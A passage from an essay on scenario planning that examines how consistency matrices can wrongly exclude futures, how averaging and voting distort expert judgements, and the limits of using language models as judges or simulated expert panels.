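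Shorter experiments can instead measure how foresight methods affect people. Derbyshire (2022), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, describes a pressing need for evidence that foresight tools work, which the pandemic made more obvious. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, used a controlled experiment with a simulated planning exercise to show that changing the usual procedure leads people to expect surprises. An experimenter could test consistency checking in the same way, for example by planting contradictions in a draft and counting how many are found by a group with a matrix and a group without one. That would show whether a matrix helps people find errors, but not whether the corrected scenarios fit the future better.

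### When everyone shares the same belief

Checking can also make a scenario set worse. The people who fill in the matrix delete combinations they consider impossible, and if they are all wrong about the same thing, they may delete the surprise that matters most. Early in 2026, well-informed analysts might have excluded the pair "a model released this year advances the frontier" and "it took less than 10^26 FLOP to train". According to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, both were true of some Claude models.

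The risk of ruling out a possible future by mistake grows with the number of exclusions. If each exclusion has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all five in the grid are right is 77%. For the roughly 83 exclusions in Duczynski's matrix for the Australian special forces, it would be little more than 1%. Exclusions that rest on the same belief tend to be right or wrong together. This makes it more likely that none are wrong, but it also means that one mistaken belief can remove many related futures.

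In *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*, Lloyd and Schweizer (2014) distinguish seven meanings of "objective" and argue that cross-impact balance, a formal method, is more objective than traditional, intuitive ways of building scenarios. Anyone can repeat the calculation with the same scores and get the same list of scenarios. But if the scores express a common prejudice, the list will reflect it too.

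Kosow also found unintended effects on the people involved. The German project left little room for creativity. In Lima, the method took influence away from the modellers and the scenario group and closed off the construction and choice of scenarios. People who object to a scenario on instinct may have a point they cannot yet express as a score, and a calculated list gives them less chance to make it.

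Unchecked scenarios also contain shared beliefs. Schweizer attributes the gaps in earlier energy scenarios to visions of the future that too closely resembled the trends of the day. In the IPCC's case, the systematic search brought back a neglected future. When writers choose five scenarios by intuition, they pass over every other combination for reasons nobody can inspect. A matrix at least records each exclusion in a cell, so others can challenge it.

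One way to reduce the danger is to mark doubtful pairs as strained instead of excluding them. However, a large grid with few exclusions may leave more combinations than anyone can read. If the group then has to choose among the remaining combinations, it should not simply drop those with the most strained pairs, because that would exclude them later on the basis of the same beliefs.

Another habit is to publish the reason for each exclusion so that readers can challenge it. The Centre for Future Generations did this for its four exclusions, but the British team did not publish its exclusions from 2023.

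The group can also say in advance what evidence would make it reconsider an exclusion. For example, better chip tracking would make it reconsider whether cheap training and effective licensing can coexist. This helps only if someone is assigned to watch for such evidence.

None of these habits helps when the table lacks the variable or value needed to describe a possible future, because there is then no cell to mark as strained and no exclusion to reopen. The remedy is to show the list of variables to people with different assumptions before judging any pairs.

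### Who supplies the judgements

Scenario teams draw on academic experts, on stakeholders such as companies and local authorities, and on published research. In some of the energy projects that Weimer-Jehle and colleagues compared, the people who ran the model also wrote the stories. This helps the model and the stories fit together but leaves fewer people to notice a mistake.

Large exercises have to divide the work. For a later set of climate scenarios, researchers surveyed 25 experts to identify 13 important factors, then interviewed 19 about how the factors influence one another. There are 13 × 12 = 156 possible directed influences. If a team assigned each influence to only one expert, each of the 19 would have a manageable eight or so to judge, but the team would not learn where the experts disagreed because no two would judge the same influence.

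When several experts answer the same question, averaging their scores can badly misrepresent their views. If half of a panel thinks that licensing strongly promotes a monopoly (+2) and half thinks that it strongly hinders one (−2), the average is 0, which means "no effect", even though none of the experts gave that answer.

Averaging can also let one expert exclude a combination that all the others would keep. The cross-impact scores for the grid rule out expensive training with few developers and disclosure rules, but only because expensive training is scored −2 for its effect on disclosure rules and +1 for its effect on each of the other two kinds of regulation. If 99 experts out of 100 see no effect and one gives these scores, the averages are −0.02, +0.01 and +0.01. Disclosure then scores 0.03 less than the other two, so the combination still fails. The team can prevent this by treating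 very small differences as ties, or by calculating a separate list for each expert and reporting how many lists include each combination.

Voting on a consistency matrix has a different flaw. A majority vote can keep a combination that every judge considers impossible. Suppose three judges assess C2-A3-R2, in which following is cheap, there are many developers and licensing works. The first excludes C2 with A3, the second excludes C2 with R2, and the third excludes A3 with R2. Each pair still has two votes in its favour, so all three pairs stay and the combination survives.

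Teams should therefore keep individual verdicts alongside the combined one and ask why the judges differ. If the dispute is about wording, such as "rarely" in the grid's definition of effective licensing, a clearer definition would settle it, while a vote would hide it. If the judges understand the words in the same way but still disagree about the world, the team should mark the pair as strained or disputed. Such disagreement can be productive, and it led to the second ending of "Arms Race".

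### Language models as judges

A language model can fill in hundreds of cells in minutes and give a reason for each. This makes large matrices practical and lets a team repeat the exercise whenever the facts change, but it isn't evidence that the verdicts are good.

One cautious approach is to have a language model produce arguments and let people decide whether to accept them. Researchers did this in 2024 while building scenarios of Earth's technosphere, meaning everything that people make and operate. Such a review measures whether people accept the model's reasoning, which is a weaker test than asking them to judge each pair before they see any argument, because a fluent causal explanation can make an unlikely connection seem plausible. A reviewer could guard against this by asking the model for its best arguments for and against every pair.

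Simulated panels replace the experts with a language model. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adapts the Delphi technique, a method for combining forecasts, for a panel of 50 simulated experts. All 50 are copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, instructed to play roles such as an economist or a policy analyst. There are 40 roles, so ten appear twice. According to the paper, this variety makes the forecasts more accurate and robust.

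Different roles do not make the judges independent, though. If n judges make errors of equal size and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, averaging reduces the random error as much as averaging this number of independent judges would:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Fifty judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about two independent judges. Even with a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to fewer than five. Adding copies of the model does nothing to reduce the effect of an assumption that appears in its answers in every role. Human experts also share beliefs, but they have at least had different careers. Using models from several companies would help somewhat, though the companies train them on much of the same text.

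*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, from March 2026, applies simulated panels to cross-impact balance, a method whose scores normally come from workshops. Its random simulations measure how sturdy a scenario is, given those scores. A scenario can be just as sturdy when the scores are wrong, so the simulations cannot replace a comparison with human judges.

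That comparison would require human experts and models to score the same matrix without seeing each other's answers. The models' agreement with the experts would then be compared with the experts' agreement with one another. If two experts give the same verdict on 80% of pairs, a model that matches each of them on 78% is, by this measure, almost as good as another expert. The cells where they differ should be examined most closely, especially the exclusions, because a wrong exclusion removes possible futures from the analysis. A model that agreed perfectly with the experts would also reproduce the mistakes they share.

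*Polyscene* (October 2026) treats scenario planning as a search for diversity. It sorts earlier methods into those that combine values by consistency, those that speed up the modelling, those that borrow planning software, and those that use language models to write the drafts. It notes that when a method uses a consistency score, that score determines which combinations count as scenarios. Starting from diversity makes a shared belief about what fits together less likely to narrow the set of scenarios.

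Choosing scenarios for diversity does not, however, ensure that they are consistent. Suppose a ministry wants three scenarios that differ in every variable, so that each of the nine values appears once. Of the 36 possible sets, only four contain no excluded pair, or six if many developers with effective licensing counts as strained rather than excluded. A ministry that looked only for variety would usually choose at least one scenario that the matrix rules out. All four sets that pass on the strict reading include C3-A3-R1, in which training is cheap, there are many developers and the law requires only disclosure.
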